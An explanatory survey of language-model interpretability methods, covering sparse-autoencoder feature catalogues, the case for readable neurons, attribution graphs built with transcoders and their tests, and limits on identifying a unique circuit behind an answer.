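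Identification means choosing a layer, because each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers has its own SAE. In one of two demonstrations by domain experts, the user typed "plant", and GPT-4o suggested a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". An OpenAI text-embedding model turned the query and all the feature labels into 3,072-number vectors, and the tool compared the query with each label by cosine similarity. It then ranked the layers by how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches each contained, and averaged each layer's three ranks. The best matches were concentrated in the early layers, and the user chose layer 4.

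In the interpretation phase, the user explored a map of that layer's features and found feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tokens it promoted included "plant", "plants" and "planted". A second chart compared how strongly each sample text activated the feature with how well the text matched the label. One text activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly, because "plant" there meant a factory. The user concluded that the feature mainly detects the word "plant" while associating it with botany.

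To validate the feature, the user entered new texts containing the word, and the feature responded as expected. The user then steered the model as it continued "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Strengthening the feature produced more botanical vocabulary, and suppressing it shifted the text towards surroundings and feelings. This is a weak test, though, because the prompt was already about a garden. A prompt on an unrelated topic, such as tax law, would have shown more clearly what the feature adds.

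The other expert looked for superheroes in layer 11. Feature 6610, "references to superhero characters and their narratives", responded to superhero names, and strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite hero is" with names such as Dr. Strange. Another feature, 9638, responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong. The expert concluded that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises. The second conclusion usefully predicts how the feature will respond to new texts, but the names tested would also fit a feature that responds to modern characters rather than ancient ones. Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 students.

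### Near in wording or near in direction?

The expert noticed feature 9638 partly because it was near feature 6610 on ConceptViz's map. ConceptViz makes this map from the features' labels. It takes the 3,072-number vector that the text-embedding model computed for each label and uses UMAP to reduce these vectors to two dimensions, which introduces distortions. It then names each cluster after words that are common in its labels. Two features are therefore close if GPT-4o-mini described them in similar words and OpenAI's embedding model gave those descriptions similar vectors. Gemma's activations affect the map only through the texts that GPT-4o-mini read when labelling the features.

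This matters because users draw conclusions from a feature's position. Three other features that responded to "Superman" and "Batman" lay in clusters named technical, medical and scientific, which the expert took as a sign that they weren't really about superheroes. One of them, 12945, did respond to a wide mix of unrelated texts. But a vague label would also have put a genuine superhero feature in the wrong cluster. The choice of layer has the same weakness, since a layer can rank first because its labels happen to use the right words.

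The alternative is to compare the features' own directions, which are the columns of W_dec. Anthropic (2024) did this when it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *i am the golden gate bridge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to others about San Francisco and California. These distances don't depend on how anyone labelled the features, so their match with geography is informative.

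The two methods can disagree. In the invented dictionary, a map of labels would probably place "rubber duck" next to "duck" because they share a word. A map of directions would place it nearer to "yellow", because the cosine between their directions is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for "rubber duck" and "duck". The directions still depend on the SAE, though, and a different SAE trained on the same model could give different neighbours.

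### Labels that fail on new text

A feature page shows texts that activate the feature, but not similar texts that don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate it, such as sentences about watermelons, and asked for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

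One test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of readability, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. A user who read the pages for those 82 features would form a sensible idea of what each one detects, but would often be wrong about whether it responds to a new text.

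When GPT-4.1-mini's texts failed to activate a feature, the cause was mostly the feature rather than a badly written text. The team showed human judges 62 of the failed texts, mixed with texts that did activate the feature and texts written for other features. The judges called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

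The 6% figure may be too optimistic for the catalogue as a whole, because Tian and colleagues dropped almost four fifths of their initial 10,000 features. The dropped features either were too rare to supply 15 examples or stopped responding to their own examples when the team shortened them. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so pages in larger catalogues are less reliable on average.

When the researchers added automatic labels to the prompt in early experiments, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think the labels were sometimes too general. A user who relies on the label alone may therefore do worse than one who reads the example texts.

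### One model, many dictionaries

Some of these missing activations have a known cause, which Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. A text about algebra should activate both, but training for sparsity favors activating only "algebra", so the mathematics feature stays inactive. The same thing happened with the activation (3, 4) above, where "rubber duck" was active and "duck" was not. A user who looks up "duck" and finds no rubber ducks might conclude that the model doesn't treat them as ducks, when the gap comes from how the SAE was trained.

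Splitting is a related problem. An SAE with a larger dictionary tends to have several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, so "duck" might become "mallard", "rubber duck" and "duck on a menu". The number of features about a topic therefore depends on the chosen dictionary size, and is poor evidence of how finely the model divides the topic.

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that no dictionary size gives the right list of features, because SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a single set of basic parts that any good method would arrive at. Even at a fixed size, training starts from random numbers, set by a seed, and different seeds can lead to different dictionaries for the same activations. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a verse mocking interpretability research, criticises SAEs for losing information and for finding features that the data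 don't uniquely determine. A feature that appears in several independently trained dictionaries deserves more trust than a feature found in a single dictionary, but an ordinary feature page doesn't show how many dictionaries a feature appears in.

Readable features can appear even when a model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) got plausible features from SAEs trained on language models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this result to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got a statistically significant "response" because they had not corrected for the large number of comparisons they were making.

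Even in a model with random weights, the token "bread" has a different embedding from the token "moon", and traces of that difference survive in later layers. An SAE can pick up these traces and produce a feature whose page shows many sentences about bread and a sensible label. Such a page would reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To show that a feature reflects learning, researchers need to compare it with features from a random copy of the model, or show that changing it changes the output in a way the random copy can't explain.

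SAE directions have some advantage over arbitrary ones. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed the 16 strongest features on a prompt in many different combinations and checked whether the effect of each combination was the sum of the separate effects. When Mistral 7B had to make a verb agree with its subject, adding the separate effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained for SAE features, compared with about 12% for randomly rotated directions that covered the same part of the activation. The SAE's directions did better in all 18 pairings of model and task. This is evidence that SAE features are not merely an arbitrary way of dividing up the activations, though there may be other good ways.

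### Two features for green

Steering is the part of the page closest to the intervention test. On AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford's language-processing group, SAEs did worse at steering than simple baselines, such as telling the model in the prompt what to write about. Someone who only wants more text about plants is therefore better off asking for it. But asking doesn't show which internal features the model uses. For someone trying to learn that, a more serious problem than weak steering is that two features with nearly identical pages can have different effects.

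The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, A and B, that activate on the prompt "What is the color of grass?" They come from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. Both respond to the word "green", have similar top texts and promote the same sort of tokens, so a map of labels would probably place them side by side. Suppressing feature B changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A has no effect.

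The two features differ in which later features they influence. Feature A leads mostly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web design, while B leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". This suggested that suppressing A would affect the model's answer when it had to give the hex code for green. When tested, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

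Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a certain prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always put that feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw for each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top texts | 0.457 |
| Top texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
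| Top texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The researchers chose these groups because their members look alike, so the scores are weak evidence about ordinary features. Within these groups, predictions based on the standard contents of a feature page were barely better than guessing. Knowing the later features improved the predictions but didn't make them reliable.

Predictions become harder still when a user changes several features at once. Ma and colleagues steered a model with combinations of features on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and tried to predict which combinations would have the largest effect. Adding up each feature's separate effect gave a rank correlation of 0.59 with the actual ranking of the combinations. Accounting for how pairs of features interact raised it to 0.78.

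An ordinary SAE lists features for every token, so a single chatbot answer can produce thousands of them, many about punctuation or particular words. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. In one example, a model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what a user would want to know. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten (74% against 95%), because ordinary features often contain specific words.

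Users can now explore dictionaries for more recent models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs for Gemma 4. These newer dictionaries can still have silent features and misleading labels.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Cammarata's essay, published on 15 October 2026, questions whether a dictionary is needed at all. He argues that the model's own neurons are already readable and that the field misread the evidence against this, some of which he had helped produce.

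Cammarata starts with InceptionV1, the image model in which he and others had found the most famous polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. When he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in small networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for specific cars. The superposition account predicts instead that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share.

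Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative values separately, since they can have different meanings. About 90% of these positive or negative sides had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what qualifies as "one thing".

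He explains the odd combinations that remain by what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated. Under superposition, the pairing would be arbitrary, and a reader who knew one use could infer almost nothing about the others.

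Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in more detail on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. The drop in ability may be larger than that figure suggests, because modest changes in loss can correspond to a lot of training, as Bushnaq pointed out about SAEs. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, and could write passages that activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

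The 95% is less impressive than it looks because the comparison was with random text. One of the descriptions covers the percent sign in phrases like "the 1%" in discussions of inequality. Hardly any random passages contain that, so the judge's task is easy. Passages about 1% milk or a 1% chance of rain would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

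Outside researchers were less convinced by the essay than its online admirers were. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata himself says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters argues that the results depend on which prompts researchers test, whereas much of the point of interpretability is to predict what models do in unfamiliar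 situations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models, and notes that methods like SAEs can find readable features even where there is no superposition. So the success of SAEs doesn't prove superposition, and neither do polysemantic neurons. In a layer with two neurons, if one feature has the direction (0.7, 0.7) and another has (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

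*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to doing so, using a language model designed so that only a few neurons are active at a time. The researchers trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to copy one with 8,192 of these sparse neurons, which it did with a normalised squared error of just 0.078. A narrow layer can therefore reproduce most of the output of one eight times as wide, as superposition requires. But language models don't normally learn by copying a wider layer, so they may not pack their neurons in the same way.

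Other studies support the practical side of Cammarata's case without relying on his explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. An active neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to prompts about the fourth Gospel and about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so it looks polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

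Neurons also work fairly well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models with single neurons about as well as with trained methods. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which usually worked less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

A catalogue of neurons avoids feature splitting, absorption and the choice of random seed, because neurons are part of the model itself. It still needs labels, which can fail in the same way as labels for SAE features. For example, the published automatic description of the "John" neuron covers only the texts that activate the neuron and doesn't mention John.

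## Can a user follow one answer from prompt to output?

A catalogue page shows what one feature or neuron responds to across many texts, but not which features or neurons produced a particular answer. To see that, a user needs a display of a single run of the model. The oldest popular displays of this kind show attention.

BertViz, which Jesse Vig released around 2019, shows a text in two columns and draws lines between the tokens. A stronger line from one token to another means that an attention head gives the second token a larger share of the first token's attention. The lines show weights taken directly from the model, but researchers disagree about whether those weights explain its answer. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they do not. In the older networks they tested, attention often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance,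 and very different attention patterns could give almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative patterns separately for each text, whereas a trained model needs one set of weights that works for all texts. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

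Even a reliable attention display shows only part of the model's computation. In the Colosseum prompt, a line from "of" back to "um" would show that information moved between these positions. It would not show whether that information was about Rome, Italy or old stadiums, or what the MLPs did with it.

### A copy of the model with readable parts

An attribution graph covers more of the run, but it describes a copy of the model in which features replace the MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, built such copies with transcoders. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation, unlike an SAE, which only describes an activation. It receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, using a wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time.

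Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

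On its own, the copy often gives a different answer from the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy:

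1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and token, they add an error node, which holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the imitation.
4. They fix the attention shares and the normalisation factors at the values from the original run.

The corrected copy is built to give exactly the original output on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. A copy made with a much worse transcoder would also match, but with larger error nodes.

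With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The link from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is a derivative: how much the target's input rises when the source rises by one unit.

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and raises the input of a "say Austin" feature by 0.5 per unit, so the link between them is 2.0. A "capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, a feature for another city contributes −0.3, and an error node contributes 0.6, for a total input of 3.5. Nobody can label the error node's 0.6, and a user can't trace it further back because error nodes have no incoming links.

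### Fifty-five boxes out of thousands

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths, then removes the weakest nodes and links. Ameisen and colleagues compare four pruning settings on one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from features still in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned parts.

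| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person then reads the remaining features and merges some of them into groups called supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged these three into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. The same grouping might make no sense for a prompt about digital cameras.

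Groups can also hide how messy the features are. To explain how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", Ameisen and colleagues made a group that includes features for other celebrities and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered all the cases they needed. The tidy diagrams most readers see therefore depend on a second network, a pruning threshold and one team's judgement of which features belong together.

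### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or have memorised that these words go with "Austin".

In the grouped graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut that bypasses "Texas", so the model can use the route through "Texas" and the shortcut together.

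All this describes the copy. To test whether the original model works the same way, the team changed groups of its features. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

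In the most convincing test, the team took a group of features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Someone who understood the graph could have predicted this answer, which would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger change.

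Some of the checks are weaker than they look. During an intervention, the researchers hold the changed activations in place up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call such agreement trivial and give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. But Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect, which made success more likely.

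Addition is a harder test because the predictions can be exact. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from 6 and 9. When asked how it did the sum, however, Haiku describes carrying the one. After Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. If suppressing the final 9 likewise made it add 6 and 6, the answer would be 92, but the model answered 91. A user could correctly predict from the graph that only the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

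Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect of removing the first feature. The copy and the original responded to changes fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. A user can therefore trust a short step between neighbouring layers more than a long chain.

Graphs can also reveal steps a user might not think to look for. When asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Steering at the line break changed the final word, but the same steering at any other token had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always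 plan or because the transcoder lacks the necessary features.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They were also judging a method they had built, so we can't use their estimate to predict how often a newcomer would learn something true.

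One reason for the failures is that an attribution graph doesn't explain attention. It shows which features contribute to later ones but takes the attention pattern as given. BertViz shows where a head attends, but not what information the head moves. For example, models complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that attention goes to that word because it followed "Aunt" the first time. Similarly, when Haiku picks 1945 from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the letter B back to the option marked B without showing how the model identified that option as correct.

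The graph also leaves out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when a question is about a familiar person. To explain why it answers such a question, a user needs to see what switched these features off, but the graph doesn't show them. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. A user can do the same, but must first suspect that something is missing.

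The features may also be too narrow to support the general explanation a user wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them. This is another case of feature splitting, so a box with a simple label may contain different features on the next prompt.

### Open models and the 2025 review

Outsiders can build these graphs only for models with published weights. A review by researchers from five organisations, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes the first replications. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship released Circuit Tracer, a free library that worked with Gemma 2 2B, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and later Qwen3 4B. EleutherAI released its own library, and Goodfire used the method on GPT-2. Users can also generate graphs on Neuronpedia without equipment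 of their own, and they had made more than 7,000 there by the time of the 2025 review.

The replications produced generally sensible graphs and reproduced many of the original findings, though with gaps and features that nobody could interpret. They often covered simpler behaviours because the models were smaller. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing a graph takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to prompts with images in Gemma 3 4B, but human experts still work out the final circuit.

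The joint review singles out three limits. The first is error nodes, which in many graphs carry so much of the influence that users can't trace the important steps. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme case in which Haiku refuses a malware request with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request as harmful. Transcoders do worst on unusual prompts, which are often the ones a user most wants explained.

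A graph also records only one run. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not how the model adds numbers or stores facts about capitals in general. Users have to compare graphs from many prompts to find that out.

The third problem is that transcoders can break up geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not for preserving how the activations are arranged. Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix, while attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits, such as one number ending in 6 and another in 9. Both descriptions can predict the same sums. Someone who sees only the graph could conclude that the model has a large table of cases and miss the regular pattern behind them.

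### Can the copy take a different route?

A transcoder may reproduce each MLP's output correctly but compute it differently. Anthropic illustrates this with a tiny network that computes absolute value using two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. A transcoder trained on this network can learn a different mechanism.

Cross-layer transcoders add a risk of leaving out steps the model takes, because their features can write to many layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues chose them partly because they shorten the average path from 3.7 steps with ordinary per-layer transcoders to 2.3. When the 18-layer model had to match Copenhagen with its country, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark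 features reinforcing each other. If the model really does that, the shorter graph omits it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the problem in a toy model whose real steps are known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Its outputs were still correct, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this replacement. The study was a one-week project, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary.

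If the same thing happens in Haiku, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin in the Dallas graph is more doubtful than the route through Texas. A transcoder that skips steps could produce the shortcut even if the model always went through Texas. It would not add a false "Texas" step, and the California swap is separate evidence for that step.

One way to avoid the problem is to build the graph from the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues did this for the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons that connect a city with its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. They needed no transcoder but still had to treat attention as fixed to calculate the links. It is encouraging that the state appears as an intermediate step in a second model, studied with a different method. However, Ameisen and colleagues found neurons less interpretable than transcoder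 features in their tests.

### Features that change places

An intervention can activate a feature that was not in the graph. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied graphs that link the features of an SAE at one layer with those of an SAE at the next. These SAEs use a rule called TopK: they score every feature, keep the k largest positive scores and set the rest to zero.

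Suppose k is 2 and three features score 1.00, 0.90 and 0.88. The SAE keeps the first two. If an intervention in the earlier layer then lowers the second score to 0.85, the SAE keeps the third feature instead of the second.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The graph's prediction | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 |
| What happens | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 |

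The graph predicts the scores perfectly here, but it assumes the same two features will stay selected. Li divides the size of the error by the size of the real change, so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. In this example the error is 0.97. A feature's margin is how far its score has to move before the selection changes. For features 2 and 3 it is only 0.02.

Such swaps are common. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Even weakening a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25%. Li's solution, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to each score and picks the top k again. On one pair for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

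In Li's test, better prediction of the features did not give better prediction of the model's output. Li put each graph's predicted features back into the model, using sentences where the model has to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error in the predicted change in the model's preference between verb forms was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph did worse than predicting that the intervention would have no effect, which gave an error of 0.237.

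The table helps explain this. The scores moved by at most 0.05, but one whole feature replaced another in the SAE's description. In the real SAEs, the change from features entering or leaving the selection was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation. Normally, the part of the activation that the SAE can't rebuild also shifts and cancels the excess, but Li's test left that part as it was before the intervention. A user who sees a feature vanish after an intervention might think the model has dropped a concept, when much of the change is in how the SAE describes a similar activation.

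The effect depends on the selection rule. For SAEs that keep every positive score, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. Li did not test Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also jump from zero when they cross their thresholds. Li recommends the margin graph to people who want to see which features an intervention turns on or off. Those who need only the changed feature strengths are better off running the model again. On a graphics processor, that took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

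### Can a program do the grouping?

A graph may take a minute to compute, but an experienced person needs about two hours to read one, according to a figure cited in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). Their method, probe prompting, groups the features automatically. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five related prompts with a similar structure. For the Dallas question, one is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program records where each feature responds in these texts, and fixed rules assign the feature a role and a name. Features with the same role and name go into one group, and a user can check which rule put them there.

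Extra prompts help because a single run can be ambiguous. In the Dallas prompt, one feature responds most strongly to "is", so a user might think it detects that word. In the other prompts, it also responds to "the" and "as" whenever "capital" comes next, so the program names it "say capital".

The Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B had 1,182 features after an initial cut, and the program put 458 of them into eight groups. A human-made version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five groups. The automatic version has a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the human-made one.

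Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups by swapping them. In prompts about each of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's features and activated those for Dallas, for Texas or for Austin. The automatic groups made the model answer "Austin" in 40 of the 49 cases, the human groups in 38, and random features from the same layers in none. Picking the most influential features regardless of meaning worked in at most 6. This is good evidence that the grouping matters, but not that automatic grouping beats human judgement. People had grouped features only for the Dallas graph, so even the trials of human groups used automatic groups for the other state.

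The success rates also come from a lenient test. A trial counted as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked, and if the default strength failed, the program searched for one that worked. The program ran the same search for the random features, so the comparison between the columns below is fair.

| Type of question | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
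|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

A user could rely more on the labels for states and books than on those for paintings. All four kinds of question combine two facts in the same way, so the results give little evidence about poems or refusals.

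### Several circuits for the same answer

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests of a graph, such as interventions, can single out one explanation of how a model reached its answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it, and the paper applies the same idea to explanations.

They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Networks can compute XOR through different steps and always give the same answers. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could look separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

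The team found 85 different circuits, or parts of the network, that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps. The team also started with two possible algorithms and used interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms passed the intervention tests perfectly in many different places. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

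Real language models might be different. Networks had fewer explanations when they were trained to do more tasks at once, up to about four, and language models do far more tasks than that. But wider networks had many more explanations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same problem in small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. An example in Goodfire's essay on readable neurons prompted the study. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but when the researchers remove 18 chosen neurons, it answers "Simba", the intermediate step. Removing 18 random neurons has little effect. Yavuz wanted to know whether a model needs all the neurons in such a group.

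Yavuz first checked which of 20 similar questions each model knew the answer to. For each of those, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and copied in their values from a question about the intermediate step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while using random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough for Qwen3, eight for Llama and seven for Gemma. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. A diagram of either subset would pass the intervention test, and a user who saw only one might wrongly think the model depended on those neurons.

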